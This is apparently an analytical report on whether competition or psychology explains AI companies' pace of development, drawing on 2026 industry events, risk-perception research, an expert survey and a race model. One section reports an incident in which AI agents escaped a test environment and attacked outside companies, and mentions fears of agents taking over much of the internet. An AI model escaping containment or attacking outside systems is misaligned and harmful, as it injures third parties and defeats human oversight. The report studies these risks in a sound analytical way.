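AI researchers often say that if they stop, China will build the technology first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason when they started, and suspect that researchers adopted it later because it sounded right. They add that people who truly feared both a catastrophe and China getting there first would at least raise the idea of a treaty.

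Given the timing, rivalry with China probably doesn't explain why OpenAI began, but it could explain why AI companies continue. Anthropic now argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they hold a substantial advantage in computing power. Its leaders have also done more of what Yudkowsky and Soares thought sincere people would do. In 2026 Amodei signed the July letter, which asked for an international effort, and later called for coordination with China on safety. But he also wants to keep export controls on chips, so he still treats China as a rival.

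### What each explanation predicts

Incentives and psychology can both explain why companies continue, so that fact alone cannot separate them. They lead to different expectations about when companies should slow down:

| | If incentives are the main cause | If psychology is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | Companies offer large slowdowns only if rivals must slow down too | Companies ask for modest slowdowns even if everyone must comply |
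| Companies under similar pressure | They behave alike, or differ according to their position in the race | They differ according to what their leaders and staff believe |
| A vivid incident | It changes behaviour by changing laws, liability or sales | It changes behaviour even if these stay the same |

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's promises in 2026 mostly fit the structural explanation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that when the company rewrote its policy on dangerous models in February, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly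 for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

The July letter rested on the same reasoning. Its signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a pause in case one became necessary. They did not call for a pause itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The Decoder noted that the signatories did not agree with one another, so they may have found it easier to sign a complaint about competition than to agree on how great the danger was.

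The signatories know the pressure first-hand, which makes their testimony valuable. But blaming competition also excuses them, and a promise that depends on every rival agreeing commits them to little if one is sure to refuse. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, dismisses Anthropic's June position on those grounds. People who made such a promise sincerely would try to get their rivals to agree.

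Amodei has tried to do this in public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September:

- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress
- governments coordinate worldwide.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, who would make promises easier to verify but would not themselves slow a company down much. The steps that would limit speed required other companies or governments to take part. There was a legal obstacle as well, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. Amodei suggested limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

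#### Fourteen days or ninety

At the end of November Amodei said he wanted a law to make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presented his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

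Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, it will take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver should stop.

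Competition can explain why Amodei would wait 14 days alone but make everyone wait 60 to 90. It explains less well why he does not want everyone to stop. He calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about rivalry. Amodei and Häggström disagree largely about how dangerous AI is, and a law that bound every company would not settle that disagreement.

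#### Slowing down alone

The companies also paused or delayed some of their work without a promise from their rivals, which the simplest race models do not predict. In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

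In *People must remain in control of the future*, a joint statement on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. But they also complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reported that they wanted shared standards so that caution would not put a company at a disadvantage.

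It is hard to tell how much these delays slowed development. Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, so outsiders cannot check how far the company moved it. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay and would recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic had already told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement to investors would have carried legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

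Slowing down may even have been good for business. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

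Explanations like these can be stretched to fit any decision unless they also yield predictions. Someone who thinks Anthropic slowed down for profit should expect it to slow down less if its lead disappears or investors object. That person also needs to explain why a company that profits from slowing down would want a law to make its rivals do the same. It might want to protect its lead, but slowing down might also be a real sacrifice that it wants others to share.

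Mowshowitz thinks every laboratory would benefit from moving more resources into safety, because safer products would spread and sell better. If he is right, the companies neglect safety more because they misjudge their own interests than because they face competition, and a binding agreement would correct only part of the problem.

### Differences between companies

The share of employees who signed the July letter varied widely. Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduces, divided the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

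| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

All three companies compete for the same customers and researchers, yet Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. This suggests that beliefs matter. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices, so people who worry about AI may have gathered there. But signing was probably also easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed. Employees elsewhere may have wondered what their bosses would think.

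Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company, xAI, conspicuously missing from the list. But Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay in September, so a lack of signatures from a company doesn't reliably indicate what its leader will say.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay suggests he thought a company could act carefully without an agreement, whereas the signatories of the call to slow down, who included Meta's own chief scientist, thought competition made this too hard.

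Position in the race might also explain the disagreement. A slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, so it should appeal more to a leader than to a company trying to catch up. That fits Anthropic and may fit Meta. It fits OpenAI less well, because Altman also supported slowing down even though Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI at its own game. OpenAI had a different reason to want change, since its agents had caused the most serious incident of the summer.

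### After an incident

In July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents escaped a test environment and attacked outside companies. Altman called it the first security breach he felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

Altman's reaction is the best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's idea that leaders had stated the danger without feeling it. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI kept racing for more than ten years while he held that view, then interrupted its training within weeks of one incident at the company.

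Amodei also cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it, which makes sense only if companies tend to learn less from others' accidents than from their own.

However, besides frightening people, an incident provides evidence about how AI systems behave, which could reasonably change the mind of someone with no strong feelings. It also changes a company's incentives. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the behaviour of the models a warning shot and urged the companies to pace development together. In August, Siegler (2026) noticed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that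 the leading companies seemed to have slowed down without any formal agreement. He compared this to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But the White House was already planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, so the companies may have been preparing for new rules.

OpenAI's later behaviour is also ambiguous. Its September pause, which the Associated Press linked to further incidents with its agents, covered more of its work than the August one. This counts against habituation, at least over a few weeks, because if staff had been getting used to such incidents, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged O-rings, the company's response should have weakened each time. But public scrutiny had also grown, and a company that expected questions from regulators would have had good reason to respond more strongly.

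Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. This is a reasonable explanation for his change of mind, although it also excuses the years in which Anthropic was catching up.

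Researchers could separate fear from outside pressure by studying incidents that a company discovers before outsiders do. If the company stops training at once, it is unlikely to be responding to customers or politicians, though it may fear how they will react later. If it waits until the news is about to come out, concern for its reputation is the more likely cause. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could check the timing, provided companies let them publish what they find.

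Anthropic's latest delay avoids part of this difficulty, because Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted it. He has promised to extend it if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. If he extends it while rivals keep training and shareholders object, competition will be a poor explanation for what Anthropic does. If he ends it on schedule, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the company finished the safety work or gave in to commercial pressure.

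## Whether structural accounts replaced psychological ones

Experts did not simply move from explaining trouble over technology by the way people perceive danger to explaining it by incentives, races and institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasized habit and optimism in 2025, and many of the earlier dates do not fit that sequence either.

Structural accounts can become more common without replacing psychological ones. Replacement happens when experts change their minds about what explains a particular thing, such as public opposition to nuclear power. But structural accounts can also become more common because people from other disciplines join the field and bring their own explanations, or because experts start to study something else, such as why reactors fail instead of why people fear them.

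A simple count of publications does not show whether experts changed their minds or people with different views joined the field. Suppose a field has 100 experts, of whom 20 favour structural explanations. Over the next decade, 200 economists and political scientists join, and 150 of them favour structural explanations. The share favouring structural explanations rises from 20 to 57 percent, although none of the original 100 has changed their mind.

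### Risk research from 1978 to 2006

Some publication dates do suggest that structural accounts replaced psychological ones. Fischhoff and colleagues published their psychometric survey in 1978, Perrow his theory of normal accidents in 1984, and Vaughan her study of the Challenger launch in 1996. In between, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck became widely known for *Risk Society*, published in English in 1992. Beck argued that modern industry produces "bads" such as pollution and radiation as well as the goods people want, and that political conflict is increasingly about avoiding them.

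But other disciplines took part almost from the start. The article *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) drew on psychology, sociology and political science. Psychologists also kept making discoveries after the structural work appeared. Melissa Finucane and colleagues published their research on the affect heuristic in 2000, 16 years after Perrow's book. *Bridging Levels of Analysis in Risk Perception Research* (Jackson, Allum and Gaskell, 2006) used the fear of crime to connect the psychology of risk with Mary Douglas's work on culture.

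| Year | Work | What it explains | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Fischhoff and colleagues | How people judge hazards | Psychological |
| 1981 | Cole and Withey | How people perceive and accept risks | Psychological, social and political |
| 1982 | Douglas and Wildavsky | Which dangers a society fears | Cultural |
| 1984 | Perrow | Why accidents happen | Structural |
| 1988 | Kasperson and colleagues | Why public reactions grow or shrink | Psychological and social |
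| 1996 | Vaughan | Why NASA accepted a danger | Structural and psychological |
| 2000 | Finucane and colleagues | How people judge risk and benefit | Psychological |
| 2006 | Jackson and colleagues | Why people fear crime | Psychological and cultural |

Perrow and Vaughan addressed a different question from the psychometric researchers, namely how organisations produce accidents. Douglas and Wildavsky come closer to replacing the psychological accounts, because they gave a new answer to the psychologists' own question of why people fear some dangers more than others. In Douglas's view, when something poisons a community's water, people tend to blame someone who was already unpopular, so their fears depend on whom they regard as outsiders. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) made a related complaint in a later article on the social amplification of risk, saying that the psychological studies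 could not explain why people notice certain features of a risk and ignore others.

Douglas and Wildavsky explained fear by shared beliefs rather than by incentives, and their theory did not replace the psychometric one. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of their approach, describes the two as the main paradigms in the social analysis of risk. It reports that the most striking division in the field was between technical analysis and "social or perceptual" analysis. On that view, both theories belong to the second group.

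#### A sociologist's use of psychology

In 1988, the year Kasperson and colleagues proposed their framework, the sociologist Carol Heimer published a review that introduced sociologists to the psychology of risk. She covered heuristics, the biases they cause, people's tendency to avoid risk in some situations and seek it in others, and how wording affects choices.

Heimer asked how much these findings matter outside the laboratory. She thought it depended on how important a decision is, how long a person has to make it, and whether competing parties describe the choice differently. For example, a patient who hears only that 90 percent of people survive an operation may find it more attractive than one who hears only that 10 percent die. If the patient hears one figure from a surgeon and the other from a worried relative, the wording should matter less. The strength of a psychological effect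 can therefore depend on the social situation.

Heimer also listed subjects that a sociology of risk would need and that the psychological research did not cover, including the role of organisations and other collective bodies. She therefore treated psychology as a possible but incomplete foundation for sociology. Her review is evidence that the two kinds of account overlapped in the decade when structural accounts were supposedly replacing psychological ones.

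#### Two disciplines moving closer

*Current Directions in Risk Research*, a review by Taylor-Gooby and Zinn from about 2005, found movement in both directions between psychological and social accounts. Psychologists had become more interested in social and cultural influences. Psychometric researchers first studied the features of hazards, then differences between groups, such as men and women or people of different nationalities. By the early 1990s, some were testing whether general outlooks, such as a belief in equality, predict what people fear. The social amplification framework then combined psychological and social influences.

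Meanwhile, some sociologists had become more interested in individuals. Anthony Giddens argued that people no longer defer automatically to tradition or official experts, so each person has to choose which expert to trust and plan their own life. This resembles the individual decision-maker whom psychologists study. Other sociologists, influenced by Michel Foucault, continued to explain ideas about risk by the way governments exercise power. (The review's last paragraph attributes the individualist trend to psychology, but its abstract and main argument make clear that this is a slip for sociology.)

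Sociologists and psychologists sometimes arrived at similar explanations. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident contaminated their land. Government scientists made costly mistakes because they did not know the local conditions or how the sheep behaved, and the farmers stopped trusting them. Psychologists have studied comparable gaps in mental models, people's internal pictures of how something works. In 2003, Cox and colleagues compared the mental models of chemical hazards held by experts, managers and workers, and found misunderstandings that each group could help correct.

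Taylor-Gooby and Zinn relied on their own reading of the literature and did not count publications. They classified theories by whether they focus on individuals or groups, and by whether they treat risks as real or as products of human interpretation. Neither distinction is the same as the one between psychological and structural accounts. For example, a psychologist can make a model more social by adding culture to it, without mentioning incentives. Their review still counts against the idea that structural accounts replaced psychological ones, because researchers would be unlikely to borrow methods from a discipline they had just replaced.

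### Writing about AI from 2006 to 2025

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on psychology than on incentives, although earlier work on AI seems to support a shift from psychological to structural accounts. Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on biases in 2006. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described their race model in 2013, Yudkowsky published the book *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed their structural perspective in 2019.

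Most of these works have different authors, so their publication order cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Armstrong and his co-authors asked what well-informed teams would do in a race, which is a different question from why people underestimate extinction. They did not argue that Yudkowsky had been wrong about biases.

Yudkowsky is the only author who appears more than once, so he is the best test of whether an individual changed his explanation. His *Inadequate Equilibria* gives three main reasons why a society full of intelligent people can keep doing something badly. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from a better one. They may have no reliable way to learn what somebody else knows. Or several parts of a system may have to change at once, so that nobody benefits from changing alone.

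All three causes are structural, and the last is the kind of equilibrium that race models describe. But the book's main examples come from medicine and economic policy rather than AI. Much of it also deals with how far people should trust their own judgement when experts disagree with them, which is a question about reasoning. In 2017 Yudkowsky was adding a structural explanation while keeping his interest in bias.

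Each work also addressed a different question. The 2006 chapter explains errors in thinking about catastrophe, the 2017 book explains failing institutions, and the 2025 essay explains why people who expect a catastrophe might help to cause one. Only the essay, which Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, compares incentives and psychology as explanations of the same behaviour among AI developers. Yudkowsky's work cannot represent the whole field, but it gives no evidence of a one-way shift from psychological to structural accounts.

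#### What the structural writers opposed

The people who proposed structural accounts in 2019 were mostly not arguing against psychology, which suggests that their accounts did not replace psychological ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to go beyond accidents and misuse. In *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019) similarly argued against what they called the "agency" approach, which consists of improving algorithms and holding particular people or companies responsible for harm.

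They illustrated its limits with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data for targeted political advertising. Regulators and the public concentrated on the illegal sharing of data, so campaigns could keep using AI to aim different messages at different voters as long as they obtained the data legally.

Schim van der Loeff and colleagues also imagined an AI system that accurately predicts, five years ahead, a 20 percent fall in maize yields in a region that grows 10 percent of the world's crop. The loss would be only 2 percent of world production. But growers who saw the forecast might hoard maize, some countries might ban exports, and a powerful country might seize a neighbour's farmland. People could go hungry although the system made no error and nobody used the forecast illegally. Some countries did ban maize exports during the food crisis of 2008.

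The paper presents the structural approach as a complement to the agency approach, not a replacement for it. It shows that structural explanations were gaining advocates in AI ethics by 2019. Psychology was not part of the dispute, so the paper cannot show that psychological explanations were losing advocates.

### What a panel of experts thought in 2025

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered the same questions anonymously in three rounds from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

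For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if nobody took new measures:

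| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe: no new measures / practical measures | Experts who named it a top concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% / 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% / 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% / 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% / 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% / 5–10% | Not in the top five |

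Competitive dynamics, the study's term for an AI race, is second on the published list, but its average is the same as those of the first and third risks. Different expectations can produce the same average. An expert who splits the points evenly between levels 3 and 4 gives an average of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe (level 5). An expert who puts 20 percent on level 5, 30 percent on level 4, 30 percent on level 3 and 20 percent on level 2 also gives an average of 3.5. The panel gave competitive dynamics a lower chance of catastrophe than the two risks it tied with, and expected practical measures to cut that chance by more than half.

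The race also ranked lower when every expert chose three main concerns from the full list, possibly because experts had rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the severity ratings for AI races came from people who study them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects, and suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the relevant field.

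Overreliance on AI, the risk closest to the operator's complacency in the Tempe crash, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the main concerns. A structural danger therefore ranked far above a psychological one for severity, but the choice of main concerns gives less support to that ordering.

The survey ranked risks, however, rather than explanations for them. Someone might build a dangerous weapon because of a race, a misjudgement or malice, and all three cases would fall under the same heading. The experts' written reasons are better evidence about explanations. According to Saeri and colleagues, experts explicitly mentioned race pressures and the advantage of being first as factors that enable the most severe risks. Several also said power would remain concentrated because of the advantages held by companies that already own AI systems.

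The panel considered users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and general-purpose developers and governance bodies such as regulators most responsible for addressing them. This is far from the old complaint that the problem is the public's irrationality. But holding developers responsible could also be an example of the agency approach that Schim van der Loeff and colleagues found insufficient. Saeri and colleagues interpret the result structurally, arguing that a developer who slows down is put at a disadvantage while everyone shares the benefits.

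The study's corresponding author, Noetel, is the psychologist who reported on Australians' attitudes to AI, so a researcher's discipline does not determine the kind of explanation they favour. The panel may be unrepresentative, because people worried about AI may have been more likely to volunteer and 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America. The study took place only once, so it can show that structural concerns were prominent in late 2025, but not whether they had become more prominent since 2006.

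### A review that found little structure

A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), from Karlsruhe and Fribourg, gives a very different impression. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic publications for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and unsuitable papers left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

They looked for discussion of the material, institutional or economic conditions a future AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and regulation, and found it in almost none of the papers. Most presented AI as an independent agent whose abilities would keep growing. Among the exceptions, Leggett compared an uncontrollable AI to a market economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of profit, and Thorstad argued that physical and economic limits would slow the growth of AI's abilities.

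Bareis and colleagues call for researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the "structural and socio-technical characteristics" of how society uses AI, so they probably don't think this shift has already happened. They criticise the focus on AI as an agent, though, so the shift they want would not be one away from psychology.

They even use psychology in their own argument. They suggest that numerical forecasts of catastrophe persuade people because numbers seem objective, and that stories of a sudden loss of control make people feel that little time remains. They combine this with the structural explanation that technology companies can gain attention and raise their value by promoting such stories.

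The review may underestimate how much structural writing exists. It covers only English-language papers that focus on existential risk and appear in the two databases, so it leaves out policy essays like Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. The search was also too early to find *Gradual Disempowerment*. Bareis and colleagues themselves say that critical work seems to appear elsewhere. They also look for a wider range of conditions than race models contain, so a paper about competition between laboratories could be structural without discussing who owns the computers.

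### Whose explanations get counted

The Delphi panel and the 81 papers differ partly because they represent different groups of people. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning how one such group produces and spreads its ideas. Its members share an interest in existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

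They examined four activities that hold this community together: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, choose a career on its members' advice, go to work for an AI company and then read the community's forums for research ideas. Members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence people who have never visited the forums. Money has also helped, as in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, supported many of the community's projects before his company went bankrupt.

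These activities could make one kind of explanation more common without changing many people's views. For instance, a large prize for the best model of an AI race would produce more models of AI races, and students who read them might write others. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the community works, not whether its members prefer structural or psychological explanations, but their research does show why a count of the community's writing might not reflect the views of experts in general.

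Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. Yudkowsky's chapter, the race model and *Inadequate Equilibria* all came from this world or close to it. A history of AI risk that relies on these works leaves out critics who had structural concerns of their own, such as the power of large technology companies and society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure.

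No one appears to have used citation or text analysis to measure how the balance between psychological and structural explanations has changed, either in risk research or in writing about AI. Researchers have mapped the links between papers on AI safety and AI ethics, but these maps show how separate the two fields are, not how each field explains risk.

A useful study would sort publications first by what they try to explain, then by the explanation they give. If structural explanations became more common only because more authors wrote about the behaviour of companies, the increase would reflect a change of topic. If it came entirely from new authors, it would not show that earlier authors had changed their explanations. The clearest evidence of replacement would be many authors who once explained something by psychology and later explained the same thing by structure. The study would have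 to cover forums, reports and policy essays as well as journals, because journals alone could miss much of the structural writing.

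## How the two accounts can be combined, and where they compete

Structural accounts did not replace psychological ones, so an explanation of AI risk can use both. The two may answer different questions, psychology may supply the beliefs that a structural model needs, or people's beliefs and incentives may keep changing each other. But the accounts also compete, most obviously when they support different remedies and a government has the time or the votes for only one.

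### Answers to different questions

The simplest way to combine the two accounts is to use each to explain a different part of the same case. An analyst can use competition to explain why a company releases a chatbot before testing it fully, and psychology to explain why people then trust the chatbot too much. *Unsafe at any AUC* allows for this by listing poor risk perception and incentives as separate preconditions of disaster. Neither explanation depends on the other. For example, the company might still have rushed the release even if people turned out to trust the chatbot no more than they should.

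The division no longer works when both accounts explain the same decision. Suppose the company tested for one month instead of three. A rival's launch date could explain the shorter test, but so could the managers' sincere belief that one month was enough. To combine the explanations, the analyst has to say how they are connected, for example by showing that the launch date affected which results the managers looked at. Vaughan did this for NASA when she traced how schedules and budgets changed what engineers thought about the O-rings.

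### The beliefs that a structural model needs

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) studied what happens when states respond to real pressures but misjudge them. In a security dilemma, many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The problem is structural because no authority above the states can enforce their promises, so even states that all want peace can be trapped in it.

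How much players' beliefs about one another matter depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Suppose a share of the stag feeds a hunter for three days and a rabbit for one. A hunter should then stay only if the chance that all the others will stay is above one in three. Hunters who trust one another too little will all settle for rabbits, although each would have preferred a share of the stag. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference.

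AI laboratories could face either situation. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each did best to copy its rival when the risk of disaster was 50 percent if one hurried and 60 percent if both did. With those payoffs, a laboratory should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 22 percent likely to do the same. When the risks were 20 and 30 percent, hurrying was better whatever the rival did. A laboratory that mistakes the more dangerous situation for the safer one will therefore think it is in a prisoner's dilemma and hurry, even if it trusts its rival completely.

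#### Felt vulnerability

Jervis argued that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual situation. Leaders may differ in how threatening they find another state and in how much they will give up for extra security. He compares France and Britain after the First World War. France felt more threatened by Germany than Britain did and at first sacrificed more for its own security, so it kept a larger army and reacted quickly when Germany asserted itself. But France also shared a border with Germany, so it may have acted differently partly because it was in more danger.

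A dispute within the United States avoids that difficulty, because both sides were advising the same country about the same rival. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

The First World War shows how much harm a shared mistake can do. Bismarck's nineteenth-century wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most European leaders expected the next war to be similar. They also believed that an army that moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the combatants had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Interlocking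 railway timetables put leaders under pressure to mobilise quickly, but the pressure was so strong partly because leaders overestimated what speed would achieve.

In the same war, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in harbour, so each navy began by preparing to defend itself. Defence also had the advantage on land, but governments did not recognise it there, and their armies rushed to attack. Armies and navies differ in other ways too, and Jervis accepts that war might have broken out even if everyone had understood the power of defence.

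#### Two opposite mistakes

A leader who does not realise that defensive weapons can frighten other countries will take their reaction as proof of hostility. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the treaty creating NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He suggested that any country claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." But the Soviet government would have objected to the treaty just as much if it feared an attack as if it was planning one.

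Underestimating a rival's hostility can be worse than overestimating it. British leaders in the 1930s thought misunderstanding had helped cause the First World War, which made them more willing to believe that Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances. Correcting perceptions is therefore not the same as persuading people to trust their rivals.

People can also overlook an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did, but omitted the possibility that neither would. Anyone who reasoned from those three outcomes would conclude that Britain should build. Katja Grace has pointed out a similar omission in arguments for an AI race.

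Uncertainty about AI may make such mistakes more likely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest dangers come from the race or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Jervis's analysis suggests that the two are hard to separate, because an ambiguous sign of a rival's progress matters much more to a government that thinks it cannot survive coming second.

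### A race between teams that underestimate the danger

A small extension of Armstrong and his co-authors' two-team race model, made for this report, shows how misjudgement and competition can add up. As in their model, the leader is ahead by *D*, both teams have enmity *e*, and a winner with safety *s* causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. But both teams believe that this probability is only *b*(1 − *s*), where *b* is more than 0 and at most 1. They judge the danger correctly if *b* is 1 and underestimate it by a tenth if *b* is 0.9.

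A team therefore thinks that winning with safety *s* is worth

*V* = 1 − *b*(1 − *s*).

To overtake the leader, the rival has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It believes that this would make winning worth almost *V* − *bD*, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*V*. Overtaking does not pay if

*V* − *bD* ≤ (1 − *e*)*V*, which simplifies to *V* ≤ *bD*/*e*.

Replacing *V* with 1 − *b*(1 − *s*) and solving for *s* gives

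*s* ≤ *D*/*e* − (1 − *b*)/*b*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. It never needs to go below *D*, because at that level the rival could overtake only with a safety level below 0, which is impossible.

With a lead of 0.2, the true probabilities of disaster are:

| | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams see nine-tenths of the danger (*b* = 0.9) | 71% | 11% |
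| Teams judge the danger correctly (*b* = 1) | 60% | 0% |

If the teams start with high enmity and slightly underestimate the danger, the risk is 71 percent. Correcting their perception alone lowers the risk only to 60 percent, because the rival would still overtake a leader that took more precautions. Reducing enmity alone lowers it to 11 percent, and doing both removes it. These numbers illustrate the model and do not estimate the risk from any real laboratory.

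*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that teams who understand the danger may still be tempted to neglect safety in order to win.

A rival that underestimates the danger makes the race worse because it overvalues a careless victory. The leader then has to drop some precautions to stay ahead. In this model, only the rival's misjudgement matters, provided the leader knows about it. The leader already wants as much safety as it can have without losing, whatever it believes about the exact danger. A campaign that informed only the leading laboratory about the danger would therefore leave the risk at 71 percent.

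The advantage of reducing enmity also depends on the teams misjudging the danger only slightly. If they see only half of it (*b* = 0.5), reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would leave the risk at 80 percent, because the leader chooses its minimum safety level of 0.2 in both cases. Correcting perception alone would lower the risk to 60 percent. With these values for the lead and enmity, correcting perception is the better single remedy whenever teams see less than 62.5 percent of the danger.

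An experiment could compare the two remedies by varying both what players know about the danger and how much they gain by winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* varied only the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) and kept the competitive structure the same. It recommends reducing competitive pressure but did not test how players behave under less pressure.

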